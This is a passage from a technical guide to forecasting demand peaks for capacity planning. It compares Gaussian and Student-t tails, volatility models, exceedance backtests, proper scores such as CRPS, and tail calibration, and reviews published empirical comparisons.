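| Demand in the latest hour | Next standard deviation, GARCH | Next standard deviation, score-driven, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 units | 114 | 119 |
| 1,300 units | 134 | 124 |
| 1,600 units | 212 | 129 |
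| 2,000 units | 330 | 130 |

The score-driven forecast widens slightly more after a moderate error and far less after a huge one.

The right response depends on what usually follows a spike. If the 1,600 units marked the start of a turbulent stretch with a standard deviation of 300, demand in the next hour would exceed the Gaussian GARCH capacity 5% of the time and the score-driven capacity of 1,341 units 13% of the time. GARCH is then the better model, although even its capacity is too low. If the spike was a meter fault or an isolated event, the score-driven model avoids a day of wasted capacity. A planner with a long record can check what usually follows by comparing the average squared error in the hours after past spikes with the usual average.

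The waste appears in real data from the share-market crash of October 1987. Harvey and Chakravarty fitted score-driven and Student-t GARCH models to 6,235 daily returns on the Dow Jones and the British FTSE index. After the crash, the Student-t GARCH forecasts for the Dow Jones were so wide that the model's standardised errors looked abnormally small for about 20 trading days. Away from extreme events, the two kinds of model gave nearly the same spread, and their likelihoods over the whole record were close. For the FTSE, one score-driven version's log-likelihood was 12 lower than the Student-t GARCH's, and another's was 2 higher.

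Harvey and Chakravarty got a better fit with a compromise that splits the variance into a long-run part, which discounts spikes, and a short-run part, which responds to the squared error as GARCH does and then fades. Compared with the single score-driven recursion, this raised the log-likelihood by 43 for the FTSE and 32 for the Dow Jones, a large gain for two extra parameters. Capacity planned this way would rise sharply after a spike, in case more follow, but return to normal sooner.

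Blazsek, Carrizo and colleagues (2017), in *The predictive performance of AR plus GARCH versus QAR plus Beta-t-EGARCH*, compared Gaussian GARCH with a score-driven Student-t model on the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2016. The score-driven model predicted the size of returns better over the whole period, but GARCH did better on days of extreme returns, such as the 235 days when the return was more than three standard deviations from the mean. The score-driven model did better on the days after those 235, but its advantage in predicting size disappeared when extreme returns were defined more strictly.

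The result for the extreme days is of limited use to a planner, who cannot pick those days in advance, as Blazsek and colleagues acknowledge. It also favours whichever model had the wider forecast, because the days were chosen for their huge returns. The result for all days is biased towards narrow forecasts, because Blazsek and colleagues scored each forecast standard deviation against the absolute return, which is usually smaller. They also fitted and tested the models on the same data.

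### The working order

The planner should model the spread first, starting with known causes and then using past errors. A calendar or weather forecast can widen the forecast ahead of a busy period, whereas GARCH can do so only after the first large error. The planner then divides each past error by the standard deviation forecast for that period and examines the tails of the results. If large standardised errors still cluster, the spread model probably needs more work. If they are scattered but too frequent for a Gaussian, the planner has a reason to use Student-t shocks. Capacity is then the forecast centre plus the forecast standard deviation times the quantile of a Student-t distribution rescaled to unit variance.

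Fitting heavy tails before modeling the changing spread can hide the changes in spread. A Student-t fitted to the pooled two-state data may have about the right 99% quantile overall, but nearly all the shortages still occur in the turbulent hours, where a better spread forecast could have prevented most of them.

No model of the spread can help with peaks that arrive without warning. Suppose the planner in the two-state example has a warning that identifies only half of the turbulent hours. Average capacity can still fall from 1,260 to 1,215 units at the 99% level. But the hours without a warning include both calm hours and missed turbulent hours, and their pooled kurtosis is 11.8, almost as high as before. The planner needs a heavy-tailed forecast for these hours, and even with the correct one, demand exceeds capacity in a quarter of the missed turbulent hours, or about 55 hours a year.

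## Checking whether the tail of the forecast is right

After modelling the spread and choosing a tail, the planner needs to check the forecast against data not used in the fit. The simplest check is to count exceedances, but the planner cannot tell from the count alone whether an error comes from the centre, the spread or the tail.

### Counting exceedances

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed what became the standard test. For x exceedances in n periods and a stated exceedance rate p, the test statistic is

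LR = 2 · [x · ln(x/(np)) + (n−x) · ln((n−x)/(n(1−p)))].

The test statistic is zero when the observed rate equals the stated one and grows as the two rates move apart. In large samples, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the stated rate is right and the exceedances are independent (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). The planner rejects the forecast when the statistic exceeds 3.84, which would happen only about 5% of the time under those conditions.

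Kupiec's test needs far more than 250 periods of data to check a 99% limit reliably. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes US rules that checked banks' 99% loss limits over 250 trading days, in which an accurate limit is exceeded 2.5 times on average. Over 250 periods, the test rejects a forecast if there are no exceedances or at least seven. A forecast with a true exceedance rate of 1% passes 90.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1.5% passes 89.2% of the time. A Gaussian plan has that 1.5% rate when demand follows a Student-t distribution with ν = 4, so the test barely distinguishes it from a correct plan.

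The planner can work out how long a record would be enough. For a one-sided 5% test that detects a true rate p₁ with 80% probability when the stated rate is p₀, the number of periods is roughly

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

With p₀ = 1% and p₁ = 1.5%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.164 and 0.102, and n is about 2,800. A record of that length would contain about 28 exceedances if the stated 1% rate were right and 42 if the true rate were 1.5%. Collecting 2,800 daily peaks takes nearly eight years. Collecting enough hourly data would take only four months if hours were independent.

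Larger errors take fewer periods to detect. At the 99.9% level, Student-t demand with ν = 4 exceeds the Gaussian plan about six times as often as stated, and detecting this with the same power takes about 720 independent periods. With ν = 30, the rate is only 1.6 times the stated one, and detecting it takes about 20,000 periods. *Testing the test* (2016), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, adds that the distribution of the outcomes affects how often Kupiec's test passes a wrong model.

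### Exceedances that cluster

A forecast can have the right number of exceedances at the wrong times. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticized most earlier work for assuming a constant spread, even where this was clearly false, and for testing only the overall rate of exceedances. Christoffersen's test checks whether an exceedance is more likely immediately after another.

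Let n₀₁ be the number of times that a period without an exceedance precedes one with an exceedance, and define n₀₀, n₁₀ and n₁₁ in the same way. The estimated probability of an exceedance is π₀₁ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) after an ordinary period and π₁₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁) after an exceedance. The test compares the likelihood of the record under these two probabilities with its likelihood under a single probability π:

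LR = 2 · [n₀₀ ln(1−π₀₁) + n₀₁ ln π₀₁ + n₁₀ ln(1−π₁₁) + n₁₁ ln π₁₁ − (n₀₀+n₁₀) ln(1−π) − (n₀₁+n₁₁) ln π].

Suppose 1,000 hours contain ten exceedances of a 99% plan, four of them immediately following another exceedance. Kupiec's statistic is zero because the exceedance rate is 1%. But the rate is 40% after an exceedance (π₁₁) and 0.6% after any other hour (π₀₁). This gives a clustering statistic of 25, far above the threshold of 3.84, so the planner should revisit the model of the spread. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of rate and clustering, with a 5% threshold of 5.99.

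The joint test is also weak when exceedances are rare. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) simulated the test's power over 572 periods, measuring the strength of clustering by π₁₁ − π₀₁. When this difference was 0.2, the test detected clustering 84% of the time at a 5% exceedance rate but only 43% at a 1% rate. At the 1% rate, power passed 80% only when the difference reached 0.5. Malecka (2021), in *Testing for a serial correlation*, calls the test the industry standard and lists several studies that found its power unsatisfactory.

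Lopez simulated 250-day records from a Gaussian GARCH process and tested several wrong models of it at the 99% level. The table shows how often each test rejected them.

| Model of the losses | Kupiec's test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, constant spread, correct long-run variance | 21% | 25% |
| Student-t, ν = 6, constant spread | 31% | 38% |
| Gaussian, spread from a weighted average of recent squared returns | 5% | 7% |
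| GARCH with the correct coefficients, Student-t shocks, ν = 6 | 82% | 92% |

The tests probably did well in the last row because they caught a mistake in the scale, not because they are good at catching a tail that is too heavy. The tabulated 99% quantile for ν = 6 is 3.14. If Lopez multiplied the forecast standard deviation by 3.14 without first rescaling the Student-t to unit variance, the chance of a record with no exceedances was 81%, almost exactly the rejection rate for Kupiec's test. With rescaling, it would have been about 28%.

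Christoffersen's test looks back only one period, so it would miss exceedances that recur at the same hour each day. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) describes a broader approach, the dynamic quantile test, which regresses the exceedances on earlier exceedances and on the forecast quantiles. The paper extends this regression from a single quantile to a wider part of the distribution. A planner could add the hour of the day or a weather warning to the regression, as long as the information was available when the forecast was made.

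### The forecaster's dilemma

After a bad shortage, managers often ask which forecast did best on the days with peaks. This comparison favours forecasts that always predict peaks. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean that varied from case to case. One forecaster knew each mean, another always issued the long-run distribution, which had mean 0 and variance 1, and an "extremist" knew each mean but added 2.5 to it.

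| Forecast | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in each case | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's forecasts are useless overall but rank best on the highest 5% of outcomes. Scores for the whole distribution reversed in the same way. The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the forecaster's information nearly determined the outcome, the correct forecast ranked best even on the extremes. Rare peaks are usually hard to predict, so planners should expect this problem.

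Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model with a changing spread scored best over all quarters, but a simpler model with a constant spread and generally wider intervals scored better on the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth.

The planner can still study peaks by grouping the records by what was known beforehand. If a 99% forecast correctly accounts for that information, demand should exceed it 1% of the time in each group, such as Mondays, days with a storm warning, or hours with a high forecast. This does not hold for groups chosen by their outcomes. If the planner looks only at hours when demand passed 1,233 units, a plan for 1,233 units will have failed in all of them, even if the forecast behind it was perfect.

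The fixed plan in the earlier example of calm and turbulent hours has the correct overall exceedance rate, but splitting the record by whether there was a warning of turbulence would show that demand exceeds the plan too often after a warning and too rarely otherwise.

### The log score and CRPS

Exceedance tests check only whether demand passed one level, while scores use the size of every outcome. A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. The two most common proper scores treat rare peaks very differently.

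The log score is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is one for z at or above the outcome and zero below it. Lower values are better for both.

Suppose an outcome lies six standard deviations above the mean, or at 1,600 units in the running example. The Gaussian log score is ½ ln(2π) + 6²/2 = 18.9. For the Student-t with ν = 4 and the same standard deviation, it is

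0.63 + 2.5 · ln(1 + 36/2) = 8.0.

CRPS is 5.44 for the Gaussian and 5.48 for the Student-t, so the Gaussian scores slightly better even though it gave the event almost no probability. The scores are close because both cumulative distributions get close to one well before such a distant outcome, and each further unit of distance adds about one to both scores.

The log score is so sensitive to extreme outcomes that a single meter fault could decide the comparison. If demand is Gaussian, the Student-t forecast scores worse by only 0.043 per hour on average, but one outcome at six standard deviations gives it an advantage of 10.9, enough to offset about 250 hours of such losses. The planner should therefore check whether the ranking stays the same without the few largest outcomes.

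CRPS has the opposite weakness. If demand follows a Student-t distribution with ν = 4, a Gaussian forecast with the correct mean and standard deviation scores only 0.9% worse on average CRPS than the correct Student-t forecast. About 98% of that difference comes from within two standard deviations of the mean. Berrisch and Ziel's CRPS results for gas prices are therefore better evidence about the centre and spread than about the far tail.

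CRPS can also penalise a tail that is too heavy more than one that is too light by the same factor. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, derived the average CRPS for outcomes from a generalised Pareto distribution. With a scale of 1 and ξ = 0.1, their formula gives 0.58 for the true forecast, 0.68 for one that halves both parameters and 0.79 for one that doubles them. A forecast would have to cut both parameters to about 30% of their true values to score as badly as the doubled one. Taillardat and colleagues say that CRPS cannot distinguish a forecaster who doubles the extreme quantiles from one who halves them. That overstates the problem for these parameters, but forecasts with very different tails can get the same score.

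### Weighted scores

Multiplying a score by a weight that is large for extreme outcomes recreates the forecaster's dilemma. If the weight is one above a threshold and zero below it, forecasters do best by putting all their probability above the threshold. A valid weighted score must also penalize forecasts for predicting peaks that do not happen.

Threshold-weighted CRPS places the weight inside the integral, so it compares the forecast and outcome only at levels z above the threshold. The censored likelihood score uses the log density for outcomes above the threshold. For outcomes below it, the score is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of staying below the threshold. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist again ranked last under both scores.

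Weighted scores don't reliably help to choose a tail. Lerch and colleagues drew outcomes from a Gaussian and compared that Gaussian with a Student-t with ν = 5 and the same variance. For extreme thresholds, the ordinary log score identified the Gaussian much more often than the weighted scores did. This agrees with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions compares their likelihoods, as a difference in log scores does.

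The lemma applies when one of the two forecasts is true, so Lerch and colleagues also tried a case where neither was. The outcomes had the upper tail of a Student-t with ν = 4, and the candidates were a Gaussian and an equal mixture of the Gaussian and the true distribution. The mixture is the better forecast under any proper score. But with 100 observations, tests using weighted scores favoured the mixture less often as the threshold rose, and the two weighted scores described above began to favour the Gaussian.

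If no outcome exceeds the threshold, threshold-weighted CRPS equals the integral of (1 − F(z))² above it, which is smaller for a lighter tail whatever the true tail is. A planner who sets the threshold at 1,500 units and scores a year with no hour above it will therefore always prefer the Gaussian to the Student-t. The threshold has to be low enough that a fair number of outcomes exceed it.

### Tails that no score can detect

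Even with unlimited data, a wrong tail may barely change a forecast's average score. Taillardat and colleagues proved that a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected weighted CRPS arbitrarily close to that of the true forecast. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) extended the result to every proper score with finite expected values.

Their proof mixes a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution F into the true distribution G. Far enough out, the heavier component dominates however small λ is, so the mixture has the wrong tail. But its expected score exceeds that of G by at most

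λ/(1−λ) · K,

where K is the expected loss from forecasting G when F is true. Since K does not depend on λ, the excess shrinks to zero with λ.

In the running example, suppose demand is Gaussian and the forecast is a mixture of 99% Gaussian and 1% Student-t with ν = 4, where both components have a standard deviation of 100. Demand would exceed 1,600 units in one hour every 116,000 years, but the forecast implies one hour every 22 years. Yet the forecast's average CRPS is less than a ten-thousandth of a unit worse than the true distribution's, which is about 56.

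Scores are still useful for planning despite the theorem, because the true forecast has the best expected score and a score can still distinguish two particular forecasts. If demand is Student-t with ν = 4, for instance, a Gaussian with the same standard deviation does worse on the log score by an average of 0.084 per period, and this gap does not shrink with more data. The theorem also does not apply to the 99% quantile, or to the joint scores for the quantile and expected shortfall that Fissler and colleagues describe. In the example, the added Student-t component raises the 99% capacity by only 0.2 units.

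Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often need high quantiles and expected shortfall, and that the tail index is only a means of extrapolating to them. The theorem matters most for that extrapolation. A good average score does not confirm the shape of the tail beyond the data, so it gives little support to a plan at the 99.9988% level. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together does not remove the problem.

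### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, by testing whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as predicted and whether those that exceed it are as large as predicted.

The occurrence ratio compares how often peaks occur with how often they were forecast. Over all periods, it is the number of outcomes above the threshold divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. A ratio above one means the forecasts gave too little probability to peaks. The table shows the ratio for a Gaussian forecast when demand follows a Student-t distribution with ν = 4. Both distributions have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100.

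| Threshold | Forecast share of hours above | Actual share | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 units | 15.9% | 11.5% | 0.73 |
| 1,200 units | 2.28% | 2.37% | 1.04 |
| 1,300 units | 0.135% | 0.66% | 4.9 |
| 1,400 units | 0.0032% | 0.24% | 76 |

A planner who checked only at 1,200 units would find almost nothing wrong. The steep rise in the ratio as the threshold increases indicates that the forecast's tail is too light. In real data with 20 independent exceedances, chance alone typically moves the ratio by about 22% in either direction.

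For the size of the peaks, the planner calculates

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

for every outcome y above the threshold t. This is the probability that the forecast gave to a smaller peak, given that demand passed the threshold. If the forecast is right, the values of z spread evenly between zero and one. With a threshold of 1,300 units, demand of 1,450 has z = 0.998 under the Gaussian and 0.76 under the Student-t. About half of all peaks in this example would have a Gaussian z above 0.9, instead of a tenth.

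Allen and colleagues combine the two checks in one plot. For each u from zero to one, the curve's height is the number of peaks with z at or below u, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of passing the threshold. A calibrated tail gives a curve close to the diagonal. The curve's height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio, and its bend reflects the sizes of the peaks. For the Gaussian forecast at 1,300 units, the curve reaches only 2.4 at u = 0.9 and then climbs to 4.9 at u = 1, because so many peaks are larger than expected. If the curve lies below the diagonal throughout, either the forecasts predicted too many peaks or the peaks were too large, so the planner needs to look at the two checks separately.

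Both checks are necessary when the forecast changes from period to period. A forecaster who predicts the right number of turbulent hours but puts them at random times can have an occurrence ratio of one. The actual peaks will then often come in hours with a narrow forecast and be far larger than predicted. The size check alone is also inadequate, because a forecast can give every level above the threshold half its true probability and still pass. Allen and colleagues prove that, for a single fixed distribution, the occurrence ratio is sufficient if it approaches one as the threshold rises.

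The planner can draw the same plot separately for groups defined beforehand, such as hours with and without a storm warning. This reveals forecast errors that cancel out over the whole record.

Allen and colleagues applied the method to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected the output of a weather model with either a logistic distribution or a generalised extreme value distribution, a family that allows heavier tails. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was much too light, so a user who chose by CRPS would have picked the wrong version for floods. The extreme value version was well calibrated overall and, judging by the plots, in the tail.

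The extreme value version did worse on the formal tests than in the plots. The tests rejected its distribution of peak sizes above 5 and 10 millimetres, and its number of peaks above 15 millimetres was doubtful, with a p-value of 0.04. But the tests assumed independent observations, and one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations at once, so the p-values are probably too small.

### Training for the tail

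The choice of score also matters during fitting. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that training on CRPS tends to give narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood when the chosen distribution family is wrong.

The hundred errors used earlier, 97 of size 1 and three of size 10, show how large the effect can be. For a Gaussian centred at zero, average CRPS is lowest where the average of φ(eᵢ/σ) equals 1/(2√π), or 0.282. This gives a standard deviation of 1.26, compared with 1.99 from maximum likelihood. At 50 units of demand per unit of error, the 99% capacity is 1,146 units instead of 1,232. Doubling the spikes to 20 would barely change the CRPS fit, because φ(eᵢ/σ) is already almost zero for an error of 10. Switching the training score from likelihood to CRPS could therefore reduce planned capacity more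 than switching families would.

Wessel and colleagues tested whether a different training score could repair the tail. They forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations, training on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and testing on the following 15 months. They defined extreme wind as anything above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5% of observations. The three models were

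- a linear model with a Gaussian output, cut off at zero because wind speed cannot be negative
- a neural network with the same kind of output
- a generative neural network that draws 250 possible wind speeds and assumes no family.

After training on CRPS, all three models were reasonably well calibrated overall, but none was reliably calibrated in the tail. The linear model's tail was too light. Wessel and colleagues trained each neural model 100 times from different random starts. The Gaussian networks had nearly identical CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration ranged from reasonable to severely wrong. All 100 generative networks had miscalibrated tails, so dropping the Gaussian assumption was not enough to fix the tail.

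They then added either threshold-weighted CRPS or a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training score. The penalty measured miscalibration as the average distance from the diagonal in a version of the tail plot. The table shows the changes on the test data, with a weight of 5 on each added term.

| Model and added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weighted CRPS | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.1% worse |
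| Linear, tail penalty | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.8% worse |
| Gaussian network, weighted CRPS | 49% better | 10% better | 0.1% worse |
| Gaussian network, tail penalty | 2% better | 16% worse | 0.1% worse |
| Generative network, weighted CRPS | 49% better | 1% better | 0.2% worse |
| Generative network, tail penalty | 57% better | 42% worse | 1.0% worse |

The 187% overstates the harm because the linear model started with a small overall error and a large tail error. In absolute terms, its tail error fell by more than its overall error rose. Still, its forecasts became too wide for ordinary winds, which would leave a capacity planner with more idle capacity at moderate planning levels. Weighted CRPS was safer because it gave all three models a similar gain in the tail and did little harm elsewhere. The tail penalty helped the Gaussian networks with the worst tails but slightly harmed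 some that were already good, so the average gain was small.

When Wessel and colleagues penalised overall miscalibration instead, the Gaussian networks' tails became 59% worse. They also tried a penalty based only on the sizes of the peaks, not how often they occurred. The observed sizes then matched the forecasts more closely, but every other measure deteriorated badly, much as the forecaster's dilemma would suggest.

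Part of the trade-off probably comes from the Gaussian output, which can give extreme winds more probability only by widening the whole forecast or moving its centre. Wessel and colleagues did not try a distribution with a separate tail parameter, such as the Student-t, which might have improved the tail while worsening ordinary forecasts less.

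## What direct comparisons have found

Most of the studies below compared the two families on real data in the most direct way, by training the same forecasting model twice and changing only its output distribution. But changing the family usually changed the forecast's centre and spread as well, so a better or worse result is not necessarily due to the tail.

### Capacity for satellite traffic

Vaca-Rubio and colleagues used one month of hourly traffic data from six satellite beams, each covering more than 500 users. Their networks forecast the next 24 hours of traffic from the previous week's, and the researchers set capacity for each hour at the forecast 99% quantile. Their main model was a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection where an ordinary neural network learns a single weight. They measured savings against a plan that always provides the maximum.

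The Student-t version saved more than 50% of the fixed plan's capacity but ran short more often. The Gaussian version saved about 30% and rarely ran short. The Student-t forecast therefore led to much less capacity, even though a heavy-tailed forecast would normally require more at this quantile level. With equal standard deviations, the Student-t has the lower 99% quantile only if ν is below 2.44. The coverage figures suggest a simpler cause than such a low ν.

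| Share of outcomes | Stated | Gaussian | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 10% quantile | 10% | 8.3% | 34.7% |
| Below the median | 50% | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Below the 90% quantile | 90% | 84.7% | 59.7% |
| Inside the central 50% interval | 50% | 46.5% | 13.2% |
| Inside the central 90% interval | 90% | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The first three rows treat the coverage reported at each level as the share of outcomes below that quantile. The Student-t's central 80% interval, from its 10% to 90% quantile, contained only 25% of outcomes.

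So many misses fall close to the centre that the tail cannot be the main problem. If the forecast had the right shape, with ν = 4, but was too narrow, its 50%, 80% and 90% intervals would have to be 4.2, 4.5 and 4.6 times as wide to reach their stated coverage. These factors are nearly equal, which suggests that the main error is in the scale. If about the same factor applied further out, traffic would exceed the forecast 99% quantile in about 23% of hours.

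The short training record probably contributed. Each beam had 15 days of training data, but the first week could serve only as input, so the network learned from eight days of outcomes. Six beams gave 1,152 distinct hourly outcomes, and the network had 82,000 to 90,000 parameters, more than 70 for each outcome. A network that flexible can nearly memorise its training data, and the fitted scale then reflects errors much smaller than those on new data.

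The Gaussian version had the same training data, but its distributions were only slightly too narrow. One possible reason is that the Gaussian log score penalises large misses far more heavily. An error ten times the scale adds 50 to the Gaussian score but only 7 to that of a Student-t with ν = 3. The Student-t version could therefore improve its training score by shrinking the scale in the hours it had memorised, with only a small penalty in the others. Vaca-Rubio and colleagues do not report the fitted scale, the fitted ν or the training errors, so this explanation is a guess.

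The test was also very small. For every model, the total quantile loss at the median is 144 times the mean absolute error, which implies 144 test outcomes, or one day on each of the six beams. A correct 99% plan would run short about 1.4 times in 144 hours, and if the hours were independent, it would have a 24% chance of no shortages. A test of this size can reveal that a plan runs short in a fifth of hours, but it is too small to confirm that the Gaussian's 99% quantile was right. The Gaussian's 84.7% coverage at the 90% level suggests that its upper quantiles were also a little low.

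The Student-t version had poor coverage but a better CRPS, at 184.9 compared with 195.3.

| Quantile loss at | Gaussian | Student-t | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 103.0 | 113.2 | 10% worse |
| 50% | 263.6 | 215.3 | 18% better |
| 90% | 155.3 | 203.8 | 31% worse |

The Student-t version had a better median, perhaps because spikes have less influence on its centre. This helped give it the better CRPS, which averages quantile loss over all levels. But a planner whose shortages cost nine times as much as surpluses should build to the 90% quantile, where the operating cost is proportional to the quantile loss. This planner would have paid 31% more with the Student-t forecast than with the Gaussian one.

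Vaca-Rubio and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network with each output. This time the Student-t had the better interval coverage, with 45.1% of outcomes inside its central 90% interval, against 30.6% for the Gaussian. The Gaussian still did better at the upper end, where 79.2% of outcomes were below its 90% quantile, against 60.4% for the Student-t. However, this was because its forecasts were too high in general, with 56.9% of outcomes below its 10% quantile.

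The advice to use the Gaussian where safety is critical is reasonable for these trained models, but the comparison is weak evidence about the two families in general. Vaca-Rubio and colleagues did not compare forecasts with equal standard deviations, fix ν, or rescale the Student-t intervals using errors from held-out data. They also report a single result for each model, so it is unclear how much the ranking would change with another test day or training run.

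### Day-ahead electricity demand

A much larger test found almost no difference between the families. In *From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions*, Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron forecast hourly demand for the next day in Germany, Poland and New England. The test ran for 1,831 days, from late December 2020 to the end of 2025, or about 44,000 hours per market. They used GAMLSS, a regression method that gives each parameter of a distribution its own equation, with Gaussian, Student-t and Johnson's SU outputs. Johnson's SU is a four-parameter family that allows both skewness and heavy tails.

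The study scored the forecasts by pinball loss at every whole percentile from 1% to 99%, and separately at the 20 most extreme, from 1% to 10% and from 90% to 99%. It also varied the point forecast that went into the model and the spread. The point forecast came either from the grid operator or from a regression that corrected the operator's errors. The spread was either constant or dependent on the calendar, temperature, recent demand and the demand forecasts. The table shows how much each change altered the loss at the extreme percentiles. The other parts of the forecast were kept at their more advanced setting, and the first two rows use a Gaussian output.

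| Change | Germany | Poland | New England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected point forecast instead of the operator's | −8.1% | −4.9% | −11.5% |
| Changing spread instead of constant spread | −2.4% | −0.4% | −5.0% |
| Student-t instead of Gaussian | +0.1% | +0.1% | −0.3% |

Even at the extreme percentiles, improving the centre of the distribution helped most and changing its family hardly mattered. Johnson's SU was also within about 0.1% of the Gaussian in all three markets. Chęć and colleagues report that some differences between families at these percentiles were statistically significant, but no family was best in all the markets. They conclude that the gains come mainly from modelling the mean and variance flexibly, which is consistent with modelling the spread before choosing a tail.

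They also let the tail parameter ν depend on the same inputs as the centre and spread, but the forecasts did not improve. If four years of training data were not enough to predict ν usefully, a neural forecaster that predicts a separate ν for every hour is unlikely to do so after training on a few weeks of data.

The near-tie is weaker evidence for thin tails than it may appear. If demand errors followed a Student-t with ν = 4, a Gaussian with the right mean and standard deviation would have a loss only about 1% higher than the true distribution's at these 20 percentiles. The gap is small partly because the quantile curves cross within this range, so each family is wider at some levels. The 99% quantile also contributes only about 3% of the total loss at the upper ten percentiles, because outcomes seldom exceed it. The observed differences are below 1%, so the errors probably had lighter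 tails than ν = 4 after Chęć and colleagues had modelled the spread. This tells a planner who needs the 99.9% quantile little, since the two families could perform equally well up to the 99% quantile and still differ considerably beyond it.

The study gives no coverage figures or interval widths, so it does not show which family would have led a planner to hold more reserve.

### Bayesian neural networks

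*Rethinking Likelihood Distributions* (Hsia, Heyen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for using the Student-t by default. Hsia and colleagues tested it in Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, so each random draw of the weights gives a different prediction. They used the mean and standard deviation of these predictions as those of the output distribution. For the Student-t, they fixed ν at 5 and set the scale to 0.775 standard deviations, which gives it the same variance as the Gaussian when the predictions are the same. But training with a different family changes the predictions, so the final forecasts can still differ in spread.

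They used two real datasets, the output of a power plant and German electricity demand. For German demand, the networks used eight days of data to forecast the next two. They trained nine sizes of network on each dataset, with 30 random starts per size. The Student-t had the lower average CRPS for eight of the nine sizes on the power-plant data and seven of the nine on German demand. The paper's summary table lists two more wins for the Student-t, but in the detailed results the Gaussian had the lower average CRPS in both cases.

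The best network for German demand had one layer of 32 units. Switching it from the Gaussian to the Student-t lowered CRPS by 15% and the mean absolute error by 16%. The centre of the forecast therefore improved at least as much as the whole forecast, with no sign of a separate gain from the tail.

In a plotted sample of German demand, the Student-t version gave narrower intervals, which Hsia and colleagues describe as more confident. The distribution's shape explains little of this narrowing. With ν = 5 and equal standard deviations, a central 90% interval is 5% narrower than the Gaussian's, and a central 95% interval is about 2% wider. Any larger difference would have to come from a smaller fitted standard deviation. That is appropriate if the centre has become more accurate, but the planner needs to know whether the intervals still contain the stated share of outcomes. Hsia and colleagues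 report that calibration did not appear to depend on the choice of distribution, but they support this with plots and don't give coverage figures at particular levels.

Their experiments on artificial data suggest that the advantage comes largely from training. They generated outcomes from a known curve and added noise of a known shape. The family that matched the noise often did not do best, though they had expected it to. With Gaussian noise, 3,000 data points and a network of four layers with eight units each, average CRPS was 1.60 for the Gaussian and 0.32 for the Student-t, and most of the Gaussian networks had failed to learn the curve at all. On a harder problem with Student-t noise, 10,000 data points and a network of two layers with 128 units each, the Gaussian did better, with an average CRPS of 1.02 compared with 1.23 for the Student-t.

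Hsia and colleagues tested five values of ν, the Student-t's degrees of freedom, on data with Gaussian noise. CRPS was 0.14 for ν = 5, 7, 10 and 15, which suggests that the exact weight of the tail made little difference in this setting. CRPS was 4.54 for ν = 2, but this does not show that very heavy tails forecast badly. Their formula multiplies the standard deviation by √((ν−2)/ν), which is zero at ν = 2, so the only scale left was the 0.00001 they had added for numerical stability.

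Hsia and colleagues conclude that the Student-t is a robust default. The evidence for this is fairly good when a network is trained to predict the centre of the distribution. They did not score high quantiles, so the conclusion does not extend to setting capacity at the 99% quantile.

### Electricity customers and road traffic

An older comparison shows the same pattern. In 2021, Sprangers and colleagues trained their forecasting network with a Student-t output (ν fixed at 3) and then with a Gaussian output. They used two datasets: the hourly electricity use of 370 customers, and the share of time that vehicles occupied each of 963 freeway lanes around San Francisco. The networks forecast the next 24 hours from the previous week's data.

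| Average over five training runs | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, loss at the median | 0.076 | 0.063 | −17% |
| Electricity, mean loss from 10% to 90% | 0.062 | 0.052 | −16% |
| Traffic, loss at the median | 0.141 | 0.108 | −23% |
| Traffic, mean loss from 10% to 90% | 0.115 | 0.091 | −21% |

The Student-t improved the median slightly more than the nine quantiles together, so most of the gain probably came again from a better centre. Its results also varied less between training runs on nearly every measure, which fits the finding that the Gaussian needed a cap on the size of its updates.

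The comparison somewhat favored the Student-t, because Sprangers and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples in each update) using the Student-t and kept the same settings for the Gaussian. Tuning these settings for the Gaussian network might have narrowed the gap.

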